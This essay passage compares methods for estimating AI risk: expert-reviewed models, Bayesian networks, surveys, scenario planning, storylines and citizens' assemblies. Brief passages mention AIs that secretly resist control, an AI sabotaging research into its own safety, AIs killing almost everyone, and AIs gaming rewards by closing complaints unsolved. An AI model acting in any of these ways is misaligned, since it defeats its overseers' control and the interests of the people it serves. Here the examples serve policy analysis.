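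For the step in which attackers run their code on the victim's machines, the team had raised its best guess from 50% to 85%. The expert thought this "a little high" and suggested 60%. For gaining administrator rights, they had raised it from 70% to 90%, which he also found a little high. For collecting the victim's files, they had cut it from 90% to 25%, arguing that cloud storage keeps logs that would expose the thief. He replied that someone has to read those logs for that to happen.

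This is a good sign for the format, because the expert could challenge the reasoning as well as the number. But the test involved only one expert, who worked in the field with the best data and knew to look for errors. SaferAI published his comments only on the three altered steps, so readers can't tell how often he objected to the genuine ones. His success also doesn't show that the genuine estimates were accurate, and the team had marked the sources for all three original figures as weak.

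A lay reader would probably have missed the first two changes, because they required knowing roughly how often such attacks work. But anyone who has worked in an office could suspect that nobody reads the logs, so she might well have caught the third.

### Bayesian networks

In their paper on thresholds, Jackson and colleagues propose that modellers use a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables connected by arrows. Each variable, or node, has a set of possible states with a probability for each. An arrow from one node to another means that the state of the first changes the probabilities of the second.

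Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new AI is good at hacking (these numbers are invented too). An attack has two steps, entering the network and avoiding detection. Each step has an 80% chance of success if the AI is good at hacking and a 20% chance if it isn't. On average each step succeeds half the time, so an analyst who treated the steps as independent would give the attack a 25% chance. The correct answer is 34%, which is half of 64% (0.8 × 0.8) plus half of 4% (0.2 × 0.2). The analyst's estimate is too low because an AI that helps with one step usually helps with the other.

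Users can update the same network with new evidence. If tests raise the chance that the AI is good at hacking to 90%, the chance of a successful attack rises to 58%. Evidence about an outcome also changes the probabilities of its causes. If an attack using the AI succeeds before anyone has tested it, the chance that the AI is good at hacking rises from 50% to about 94%. Users can also set any node to a hypothetical state and see how the other probabilities change, or vary one node at a time to find which affects the result most.

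SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, but mainly to combine the steps of particular attacks, and it keeps them simple. For example, it does not model the increase in attackers that one would expect when attacks are more likely to succeed. Jackson, Raman and colleagues want broader networks that include defences and deployment conditions and give the probability that an AI has crossed a threshold. Their research proposal uses phishing as an example and notes that analysts have already used such networks for rare accidents such as ship collisions.

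The networks have drawbacks. A yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no influences can need 1,024 separate probabilities, one for each combination. Standard networks also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to show attackers and defenders responding to each other. And the networks need constant updating, sometimes from biased sources. For example, a security company may exaggerate the threat that its product stops.

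The diagram may be more useful to a non-expert than the numbers. For example, a bank clerk who has dealt with fraud could notice that the diagram has no arrow from staff training to the success of phishing.

### Surveys and the wording of questions

Asking experts for the final answer takes much less work than building a model, but the answer can depend heavily on how the question is framed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2047. Another group estimated the same for every occupation, and their even-chance date was 2116.

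An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, but they were 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that the questions were presented differently. The first told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The second didn't, and it alone came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver. Respondents may also have thought of tasks and jobs as more different than they are.

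A second comparison gives clearer evidence that wording affects the estimates. Half the researchers, chosen at random, gave the probability that a milestone would arrive within a fixed number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50. The others gave the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that could do every task, the 50% point was 34 years away with the first wording and 17 with the second.

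Any single date from such a survey therefore deserves little trust. Changes over time are more reliable, because repeating the same question can reveal a real shift in opinion even if its wording biases every answer. The previous year's survey, with both wordings combined, had put the same milestone 37 years away, so forecasts had moved closer even by the more cautious of the two 2023 figures.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel designed for this purpose. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, along with members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, also from the institute, describes the panel's eighth round, which repeated a question from the first round about AI's effect on society by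 2040.

The panel also makes short-term forecasts that anyone can check. In the fourth round, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the median forecast appears to have been about five years too late. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that forecasters in a separate survey about 2025 were about right on benchmarks but underestimated AI companies' revenue growth.

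The panel's best-known error was in the reporting. The institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that the question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of events at the end of 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate would still have answered 23% if she expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid".

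The institute changed its report to match the question. The challenge came from an outsider and required no knowledge of AI, only a patient reading of the published questionnaire. The same critique mentions an earlier institute survey on existential risk, in which a change of wording altered people's estimates by a factor of 750,000.

Readers can inspect the MIT study by Saeri and colleagues in a similar way. MIT's *Severity & Concern* page shows how the experts divided their probability among the five levels of harm, with and without mitigations. This is useful because the published averages hide sharp disagreement about the chance of catastrophe. The 95% interval around the 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, measures how precisely the study estimated the panel's average, not the range of expert opinion. Even a precisely estimated average could be wrong. Some experts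 also volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than most.

Some surveys also ask what would change the experts' minds. In a pilot that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up threefold, fitting six years of advances into two. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% under the condition that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Eighteen people is a small sample, but a reader can watch for that condition and ask the forecasters to update if it is met.

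### What the specialists could not solve

The 22 specialists whose workshop Jackson and colleagues reported mostly want this kind of modelling to succeed, which makes their criticisms more persuasive. One problem they raised is that parameters may be correlated, and the number of pairs that might move together grows quickly, from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten. Estimating these correlations requires more numbers, which may be so uncertain that they make the model worse. Participants doubted that extra detail was worth adding when the data were poor, since it could create a false sense of accuracy.

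Another problem is that the total is too low when the model leaves out some kinds of attack. This may not matter to someone choosing between two defences, but it matters a great deal to someone certifying that an AI is safe, because a $96 million loss from one kind of attack does not show that the loss from all kinds is below $100 million.

The most serious difficulty is that analysts have no outcomes to check the probabilities against. They can test a flood model on past floods, but models of AI catastrophe are meant to help prevent the events that would test them. Scenario planners conclude that such probabilities are too unreliable to use. The workshop participants did not resolve the problem but proposed several partial remedies.

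Analysts could build several models of the same risk with different assumptions. If the results differ, comparing them shows which assumptions matter. If the totals differ but the same defence ranks first in every model, a government can act on the ranking. Jackson and colleagues compare this with weather forecasting, where analysts combine models and give more weight to those with better records. The comparison is limited because weather models are tested every day, while models of AI catastrophe have no track record. Several models could also produce the same result because they all omit the same thing.

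Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see how much the answer changes. If plausible inputs can reverse the conclusion, nobody should rely on it. This analysis can't show that the model is right, but modellers could check that by testing individual steps. In an uplift study, for example, researchers measure how much better novices perform a task with an AI's help, and modellers can compare the result with their own estimate for that step. SaferAI hopes to register in advance what its models predict for such tests.

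The most helpful remedy for outsiders would be a running list of assumptions, with the evidence for each and the modellers' confidence in it. In the invented example, "victims have no AI of their own" would appear next to the 6% success rate. A network administrator who had just installed an AI tool would then know which number to dispute.

A non-expert who challenged a risk estimate would still need someone to answer her. Some participants wanted AI companies to produce the basic risk models and independent evaluators to challenge them. They were more hesitant to involve many more people. Doing so might make the process more legitimate, but it would also make agreement harder and give interested parties more chances to apply pressure.

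## The case for several futures without probabilities

Scenario planners doubt that better models can make up for the missing track record. They distinguish risk, where analysts can work out the odds, from deep uncertainty, where people disagree about how the world works and can't list the possible outcomes. They argue that under deep uncertainty, a government does better to write several exploratory scenarios and look for plans that work reasonably well in all of them.

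*Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) traces scenario planning to the French government, the US military and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1950s. The oil company Shell brought it into business in the 1970s.

### The argument against extinction probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Their reason is that nobody can justify such an estimate to a sceptic.

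Car insurers justify their estimates by counting past accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Forecasters have used animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither is much evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts, and physics lets them extrapolate to large ones nobody has observed. AI risk depends on technical progress and politics, and we have no comparable theory of either.

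That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good record on other questions is weak evidence that a forecaster can judge very unlikely events. In it, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another knows it too but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million disaster ten-thousandfold. Her scores would be only slightly worse, because few events are that unlikely and the penalty on each is tiny. Under a common scoring rule, showing reliably that she is worse would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts if the two forecast different events, or about a hundred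 thousand if they forecast the same ones. Even the smaller number is far more than forecasters usually make.

They also object on political grounds. They think a state that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the release of open AI models, owes those people reasons they could reasonably accept, and that a guess doesn't qualify.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies most strongly to bare numerical estimates for unprecedented disasters, like those in the survey by Saeri and colleagues. It has less force against SaferAI's models of cybercrime, for which loss records exist. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results and economic effects, because enough of these forecasts can be checked against outcomes to score them.

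### Building four futures from two uncertainties

The best-known alternative is the scenario-axes method. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the UK's Government Office for Science, explains to civil servants how to use it, and the same office's workshop plan, *Scenarios* (2024), adds a way to test policies. Together they describe five steps.

1. List the forces driving change in a policy area, and sort them by how important they are and how uncertain their outcomes are. Keep those that are both important and uncertain, ideally at least ten.
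2. Turn each one into an axis between two opposite outcomes, such as high and low productivity growth.
3. Choose two axes that are independent of each other, for example one technological and one social.
4. Cross them to get four futures. Describe work, politics and daily life in each, and give them neutral names, so that nobody's favourite sounds like the right answer.
5. Examine the policy in each future and write down what would make it work there. Keep what holds up in all four, and change or drop the rest.

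Suppose a health ministry wants to protect hospitals from AI-assisted cyberattacks. It chooses two axes: whether AI becomes slightly or much better at hacking, and whether a few companies control the best models or anyone can download them. One of its plans is to require AI companies to detect and block criminal users. The other is to pay for offline backups and regular drills, so that hospitals can keep working without their computers.

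| Future | Rule for AI companies | Backups and drills |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better, few companies | Works | Work, but cost a lot for a modest threat |
| Slightly better, anyone can download | Mostly fails, with limited damage | Work |
| Much better, few companies | Works, if companies catch most criminals | Work |
| Much better, anyone can download | Fails badly | Work, and matter most |

The backups work in every scenario, but the rule works only if criminals use models that a company can monitor. A hospital manager can see this without having an opinion on how fast AI will improve.

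Two axes leave out a great deal, however, and they may not be independent. If only a few companies can afford to train the best hacking models, "much better" and "anyone can download" will rarely occur together, and the most alarming row of the table may be close to impossible. Readers should therefore challenge the choice of axes first. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), for instance, uses AI advances and talent trends, but a trade unionist might have preferred an axis for who receives the profits.

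### Climate storylines

Climate scientists have a stricter way to write futures without probabilities. In *Storylines*, Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues (2018) define a storyline as a course of past or plausible future events that is consistent with physics. They don't estimate how likely a storyline is before studying it. They concentrate on what drives the events and whether those drivers are plausible.

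One example is a flood in the Swiss Alps in October 2011. A cold front brought heavy snow, and about two days later a warm front arrived with a band of very moist air. Rain fell on the melting snow, and mudflows blocked roads and a tunnel. Planners can simulate these events with the warmer, wetter air of a future climate and see what else would flood, without knowing how often the sequence will recur.

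One of the four reasons Shepherd and colleagues give for using storylines is that people respond more readily to events than to statistics. Their evidence from New York is mixed, though. From 1995, studies using specific imaginary storms warned that the subway would flood. A new station costing about $550 million still opened in 2009 without substantial flood protection, and Hurricane Sandy flooded it. But the studies did lead transit staff to take a cheap precaution, removing signalling equipment from tunnels before the storm, which may have cut the recovery from a month to a week.

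Storylines also help with decisions, because planners can start from a weak point and work backwards to what would break it. This often reveals combinations of events that are not extreme by themselves, such as a swollen river and a storm surge.

Storylines also separate what scientists understand well from what they don't. Theory, observations and models all indicate that the air will become warmer and moister, but the models give different results for winds and storm tracks. Averaging those results can produce a pattern that no single model predicts. Researchers can instead fix the amount of warming and write a storyline for each plausible change in the winds. For winter storms in central Europe, the gap between the most extreme storylines was as large as the effect of several degrees of global warming.

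The last reason is to explore outcomes that the standard models miss. Weather models failed to forecast the Swiss flood because they could not represent a very local air current. The Dutch Delta Commission split sea-level rise into its components and described how each might behave under extreme warming, laying out the evidence so that others could challenge it. When researchers later projected an even higher rise, the Dutch flood-defence programme commissioned a new study of the consequences.

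In the Dutch case, an objection led to an official response, which is close to what a critic of AI estimates would want, although the objection came from scientists. But AI has no equivalent of the physics that rules out impossible storylines, so experts can disagree about whether an AI storyline could happen. Separating the better-understood factors from the rest should be easier to apply to AI. For example, a government could assume one rate of growth in computing power and write separate storylines in which training does and does not make AIs deceptive.

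### Official scenarios for AI

Governments have mostly built AI scenarios from more than two uncertainties. In 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science developed its first set from five, each with two extreme outcomes, which gives 32 combinations. The team removed those that made no sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. More than 70 experts contributed to the set.

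*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the Government Office for Science's new set, covers six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation. The scenarios assume that the UK government does not intervene, so that departments can test their own policies against them.

| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of mental tasks | Limited use, few job losses, most harms contained |
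| Open Frontier | The same | Open models catch up, and misuse spreads |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most mental tasks | An economic boom, with people still supervising |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Mass job losses, with profits going abroad |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all mental tasks | An arms race, and AIs that secretly resist control |

The Government Office for Science says the likelihood of each scenario is outside its report's scope. Yet the report's key findings include a forecast that the market for the most advanced AI will "remain highly concentrated". In the Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete in that market, so the office apparently considers this scenario less likely than some of the others.

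The OECD's scenarios focus on AI's abilities. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They say they assign no probabilities, but they report that the experts they consulted expected abilities in line with the "slows" and "continues" futures. All the experts considered a wide range of outcomes plausible.

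The choice of which futures to include in a set also reflects a view about likelihood. In the OECD future with the least progress, AI plateaus at roughly its late-2025 level. The British set includes no such plateau, and even in Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code by 2030. Progress during 2026 has justified leaving out a plateau at the 2025 level, although AI could still stall at a higher one.

Hobbs and colleagues give readers something specific to dispute, because they list evidence both for and against a future. As evidence against acceleration, they cite a trial in which AI assistants did not make expert programmers more productive. METR has since measured a small speed-up, so a reader could reasonably ask them to revise that entry.

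### Readers who supply their own odds

The main objection to leaving out probabilities is that decisions need them. A ministry with one budget can't prepare equally for every future, so it has to treat some as more important. If the scenarios come without weights, readers will supply their own, probably without noticing or explaining that they have done so. Writers of emissions scenarios have had the same dispute for years.

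There is some evidence that this happens. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of climate scenarios published by 24 large Australian companies, whose assumptions varied so widely that the companies had room to pick the futures that suited them. Planners at NASA's Johnson Space Center wrote three futures that accounted for the growing abilities of private companies and other countries. At a retreat in 2006, the centre's leaders rejected these futures and wrote more traditional ones. Many of the leaders believed that commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, but SpaceX began flying NASA's astronauts in 2020. The leaders had in effect given the commercial future a probability near zero, and they might have had to defend that probability if it had been written down. The exercise was still useful, because the centre later adopted some of the planners' ideas about partnerships.

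Publishing a number doesn't guarantee that people will use it sensibly. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They would reserve the word "optimist" for estimates about a thousand times lower.

### Looking for the conditions under which a plan fails

Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, is one reply to the objection. Analysts begin with a plan instead of a forecast. They run it through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, look for what the failures have in common, and then try to improve the plan. Decision-makers ask only at the end whether the remaining conditions for failure are likely enough to worry about.

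In the hospital example, again with invented numbers, the rule costs $10 million a year. It prevents 80% of the losses from attacks that use company-run models and none from attacks that use downloaded ones. The backups cost $30 million a year and halve all losses. The rule "fails" if its cost plus the remaining losses is higher than the same total for the backups.

| Yearly losses with neither plan | The rule fails if downloaded models cause more than |
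|---|---|
| $50 million | 87.5% of losses |
| $100 million | 62.5% |
| $200 million | 50% |
| $400 million | about 44% |

The rule therefore fails when attacks are costly and downloaded models cause a large share of the damage. The ministry can learn this without forecasting either quantity, and it now knows to monitor both.

Some weighting is still necessary, but it can be much rougher. Suppose losses would be $100 million, and downloaded models will cause either 20% or 90% of them. The rule is $34 million cheaper than the backups in the first case and $22 million more expensive in the second. On average, the backups cost less only if the second case has a probability above about 61%. Two officials who put that probability at 10% and 40% don't need to resolve their disagreement, because they would both choose the rule.

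They might still be wrong, since the method depends on a model whose form someone has to choose. Here, the model leaves out the option of doing both. It also counts only money, so a ministry that cares more about deaths during a blackout might reasonably buy the backups anyway.

People affected by a decision can help choose what counts as failure. Shepherd and colleagues describe an exercise in the Upper Colorado River Basin, where researchers tested a model of the water supply under three simulated climates, with and without a legal change to how water is diverted. Local stakeholders helped write the storylines and said which measures of the water system mattered to them.

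### Resilience as a plan for many futures

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something close to this approach. They want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, develop this into a programme for a new research organisation. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society.

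For example, AI may speed up the discovery of drugs while clinical trials still take years. Unlike some sceptics, Kapoor and colleagues also want to know how regulators could make testing faster. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to be able to withstand misuse instead of relying mainly on well-behaved AIs. They call this resilience, of which the hospital backups are a small example, and consider it the most neglected defence.

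Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. In a comment on the 2024 essay, one reader pointed out that this is hard to know if nobody can estimate that risk. The reader added that a robust policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

Resilience does well if the risk is low or moderate, since hospitals have other reasons to want backups. It may do badly in a future like the race ending of *AI 2027*, because drills would not save a hospital from superintelligent AIs that set out to kill almost everyone. A supporter of robust decision making would count that as a condition under which the plan fails and ask what could be added to the plan. Restricting AI development is an obvious addition, but it would needlessly sacrifice some of AI's benefits if the danger never came.

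The case for putting resilience first depends partly on a forecast that institutions will slow AI's effects enough for defences to keep up. Kapoor and colleagues are testing part of that forecast by giving AIs long, open-ended research tasks, and expert reviewers have so far rejected the papers the AIs produced. Other parts need the expertise of people such as nurses, court clerks and teachers, who know a good deal about how quickly a hospital, court or school can change. AI forecasters have no obvious advantage over them on that question.

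## The case for letting the public frame the questions and write the scenarios

Advocates of public participation want people such as nurses, court clerks and teachers to take part before anyone builds a model or writes a scenario. They argue that experts have already decided what counts as a risk by the time they translate an estimate into plain language. For example, a nurse may worry more about an AI that misjudges which patients are urgent than about cyberattacks. If the experts modeled only cyberattack losses, she could successfully dispute every number in the model, and it would still contain no estimate of the risk that worries her more.

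Choosing the question often involves a value judgment. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom. Austin points out that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. An analyst who takes Altman's view for granted will ask how to limit the bad things cheaply, and may never ask whether the people who suffer them agreed to the trade.

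### How pictures of the future narrow the options

Oldenburg and Papyshev make an academic version of this argument in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025). They study "sociotechnical imaginaries", roughly the pictures people share of how technology and society will develop together. They compared manifesto-like texts from three groups: people who warn of an AI catastrophe, accelerationists who want to unleash AI, and critical scholars who focus on present harms rooted in inequality. In these texts, the groups differed in the future they hoped for, their diagnosis of present society, their view of science, and how much control they thought people had over AI's risks.

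Suppose a city wants an AI to decide who gets housing benefit. Someone worried about catastrophe might ask whether the system could escape human control, and find almost no risk. An accelerationist might ask how many families would get their money sooner, and a critical scholar might ask whom the system would wrongly refuse. Each could answer their own question correctly and still recommend different rules.

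Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that such pictures can enter policymaking and narrow the space for alternatives. Manifestos are good evidence of what campaigners assume but weak evidence of what regulators do, since a regulator may hear from all sides. Oldenburg and Papyshev prefer pragmatic regulation to speculative dogma, but pragmatism isn't neutral either, because a regulator who waits for practical evidence of harm in effect sides against people who expect the worst harm to come without warning.

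### An assembly on the pace of AI

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore makes the same complaint about forecasters. She argues that in *AI 2027*, elites manage a catastrophe on the public's behalf, and that in *Europe 2031*, a similar forecast about Europe's economic decline, the public is at best an audience for someone else's plan. Neither forecast addresses what ordinary people want from AI. She thinks people respond to a positive story "they had a hand in writing".

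In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang proposed a citizens' assembly on how fast the leading companies should develop AI. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both just said that progress should be slower, but each company fears that its rivals will race ahead. The American and Chinese governments have the same fear. Landemore and Tang compare this to the stag hunt from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal.

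A made-up example shows why trust matters so much here. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each company, a lead in the race is worth 15 and a disaster is worth 0. If racing ends in disaster 80% of the time, it is worth 3 on average (20% of 15). A company that slows down while a rival races gets nothing. With one rival, it should therefore slow down only if it thinks the rival is more than 30% likely to do the same. With five rivals who decide independently, each would have to be more than about 79% likely to slow down, because the slowdown fails if any one of them races (0.79⁵ is about 0.3).

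Landemore and Tang want to build this trust through verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators access to their systems, but the companies engage the evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, so a rival government has little reason to be reassured. The assembly would therefore have to be independent of both companies and governments.

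However, with these numbers, the comparison with a stag hunt holds only if the chance of disaster from racing is above one in three. If it is only 20%, racing is worth 12, which is more than the slowdown, so a company would race whatever its rivals did, and no witness could change its mind. The assembly's members would therefore still have to judge probabilities that experts can't agree on.

### Asking people what they want to protect

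Frazier introduced his October 2026 interview with Tang by noting that polls give only a broad idea of public opinion. For example, Austin cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction until safeguards exist. That figure doesn't show which safeguards would satisfy them. In an interview published by the transcript archive SayIt (2025), Tang complained that polls make people choose from a few fixed answers, whereas people who deliberate can come up with new ones.

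In another conversation published by SayIt (2025), Tang says that asking people how they feel about AI governance is too vague to produce useful answers. Tang's team instead asked people to describe their ideal life alongside AI in 2040, and then to name the immediate problems that stood in the way. Most settled on online fraud, deepfakes and fake people. In effect, the participants wrote short scenarios and used them to choose a question.

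The prompt still gave people who would rather live without AI in 2040 no obvious place to start. Landemore would ask people what they want AI to do for them, "if anything", which lets them answer that they want nothing from it.

In a transcript on SayIt, Tang also describes how Taiwan's government holds a separate assembly for each category of AI risk and invites people harmed by that kind of system. This makes existing harms harder to overlook, but it helps less with future systems because they have no victims to invite yet.

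Forecasters usually ask when AI will reach some level of ability. According to SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang would ask whether society's capacity to check for damage is keeping pace. In Tang's view, safe uses such as translation should speed up, while computing power meant for systems nobody understands should go to safer work. A government could measure part of society's capacity to check for damage by tracking how long AI-related harms go unnoticed. In *6-Pack of Care*, Tang and Green add questions about who gets heard, how people repair failures and when a system should stop. They present their approach as a complement to technical safety research and say it can't solve the problem of controlling the most advanced AIs.

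The Citizens' Track on AI is a looser effort than the proposed assembly on pace. The campaign wants citizens to have a place in international talks, and it wants local decisions about AI to draw on everyone they affect. In September 2026 it was running workshops to design a toolkit that communities could use to hold their own assemblies. Its interim secretariat, the campaign group Connected by Data, had already listed several possible designs. In one, described in the group's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), partners would hold local dialogues within a common framework and a global report would combine the results. That would let more people take part, but whoever wrote the framework and the report would have a great deal of influence.

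### Stories by people who read, write and build

In *Anticipating impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) tried out a way to collect scenarios from many people at once. In August and September 2023, they recruited 156 EU residents through an online survey panel: 52 news consumers, 52 content creators (such as journalists and copywriters) and 52 technology developers.

Participants first read about what generative AI could do, where it failed and how it was developing. Each then wrote a story of at least 1,000 characters about its effects on the news. The researchers asked them to make the stories creative, specific, believable and plausible. Each participant wrote about someone in their own role, whether news consumer, creator or developer. Everyone earned £11, and those who wrote the best tenth of the stories earned another £2. The researchers disabled pasting to discourage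 people from using a chatbot to write their stories.

Participants then explained what could reduce the harm in their story and who should be responsible. Finally, they considered whether the story would change under a rule the EU was drafting at the time, which would require clear labels on AI-generated content. Scenario planners test policies in a similar way, but here the people judging the policy had written the scenarios themselves.

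Kieslich and colleagues removed 20 stories that were off topic and 17 that showed at least two signs of AI authorship, such as a writing time of under 20 minutes. Two researchers separately labelled the harms in 30 of the remaining 119 stories, compared their labels and agreed on a joint list. One of them then labelled the rest, adding to the list when a new harm appeared. The table shows some of the harms associated with each group.

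| Kind of harm | News consumers | Content creators | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Mental and physical harm, addiction, damaged reputations | Addiction, damaged reputations | Physical harm |
| Work | Competition, job losses, lost revenue, changing roles | Competition, job losses, lost revenue | Job losses, unemployment |
| Autonomy | Losing one's bearings, machines acting by themselves | – | Loss of control |
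| Law | Copyright | Legal action | Legal action, free expression, lack of regulation |

All three groups wrote about errors, sensationalism and bias. News consumers wrote much more about well-being than the other two groups did. One news consumer wrote about a man who recognises his own drawing, which someone has reworked without his permission.

The study is weak evidence that different people notice different risks, because each group had a different main character. A story about someone reading the news will naturally focus on how the news makes them feel. Giving every group the same character would have been a better test, but people in a pilot had found it hard to imagine unfamiliar characters. The writers were also not representative of the European public. All of them said they were fluent in English, 106 of the 119 were white and 84 had a degree.

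### From a story to a measurement

A lay writer's story can be the starting point for a calculation, whereas the AI Futures Project began with forecasts and turned them into a story. One content creator in the study described a newsroom where publishing first had come to matter more than accuracy. An analyst could turn this into a chain of events in which a newsroom adopts AI, publishes more and faster, checks less, and misleads more readers.

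Each step gives an analyst something to measure, such as the time between an event and the first report of it, or the share of articles that contain a serious error. In a made-up example, a newsroom doubles its output from 20,000 to 40,000 articles a year, and the share with a serious error rises from 2% to 3%. The number of articles with a serious error then triples, from 400 to 1,200. An analyst could ask experts to estimate these values or measure them in newsrooms that already use AI.

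The writer can then challenge the translation. She might object that newspapers correct only the errors someone notices, or that her story was about shallow articles, not false ones. She needs no training to do this, because she knows better than the analyst what she meant.

Kieslich and colleagues classify harms but don't estimate how likely they are. Counting how many people mention a harm would be a poor substitute, because the people writing the scenarios may all have read the same headlines. Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026) have since developed the method into a guidebook for researchers and officials, *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)*. They want it to supplement existing risk assessments, which they think pay too little attention to how AI may affect different people. It could help choose the "systemic risk scenarios" that developers are already asked to write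 under the EU's code.

### What lay writers may miss

If people struggle to imagine an unfamiliar job, they will probably find it even harder to imagine a technical failure that nobody has seen. A newspaper reader in 2023 was unlikely to think of a scenario like the one in *AI 2027*, in which an AI sabotages research into its own safety.

A short explanation of how AI can go wrong helps lay writers a good deal. In the September interview on SayIt, Tang compared some AIs to a pupil who cares only about coming top and might break into the teacher's office to steal the answers. A call-centre worker who hears this could write a believable story about an AI that is rewarded for closing complaints and closes them without solving anything. She may know better than any AI researcher which customers would suffer, but she would be applying a kind of failure that Tang had already described. Lay writers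 are more likely to find new victims of a known failure than to discover a new kind of failure, so they need specialists for that.

### Who writes the brief

Someone still has to choose the topic, the experts and the reading material. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 representative Americans, who would choose three "constitutions", documents setting out how an AI should behave. They would first spend three months studying material compiled by experts from government and industry. They would then choose from existing drafts, some by AI companies, instead of writing their own. If none of the drafts covered job losses, the members could do little about it.

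Kieslich and colleagues also limited the subject to harms to the news, so a participant whose main worry was AI in hospitals could not choose that instead.

Organisers can publish the brief and let assembly members call their own witnesses and add questions. This makes the organisers' influence easier to see but doesn't remove it. Risk models have the same problem, since the modellers decide which few kinds of attack to study. A well-run assembly at least gives outsiders a formal chance to object to the selection.

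Most assemblies also disband after making their recommendations, so their members can't easily insist on an answer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on random selection and deliberation, and should pay more attention to enduring publics. A trade union or patients' association, for example, can still press a ministry for a reply two years later.

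### Whether assemblies can keep up with AI

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved by years within months, so an assembly that spent a year on one might end up debating a date he had already abandoned. Landemore, Sorota and Tang proposed assemblies on AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), but Landemore now doubts there is time to begin with a full, in-person global process.

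Landemore therefore suggests three stages. AI companies would first consult hundreds of millions of people through their chatbots and produce draft principles within months. People would then discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators. Later, local and national assemblies would lead to a global one that could amend or replace the draft. She notes that Anthropic's AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 users in one week in 2025. This is good evidence that companies can collect answers quickly, but it doesn't show that they can organize deliberation, because the users only answered an interviewer's questions.

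The fast stage has other drawbacks, most of which Landemore acknowledges. Chatbot users don't represent humanity. *The Economist* compared 25 AI models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's, so a model that summarises people's answers may distort them. Landemore would report regional differences and have several models debate the draft, but a few companies would still control all the models. Their control is hard to reconcile with the independence from AI companies that she and Tang asked for a month later.

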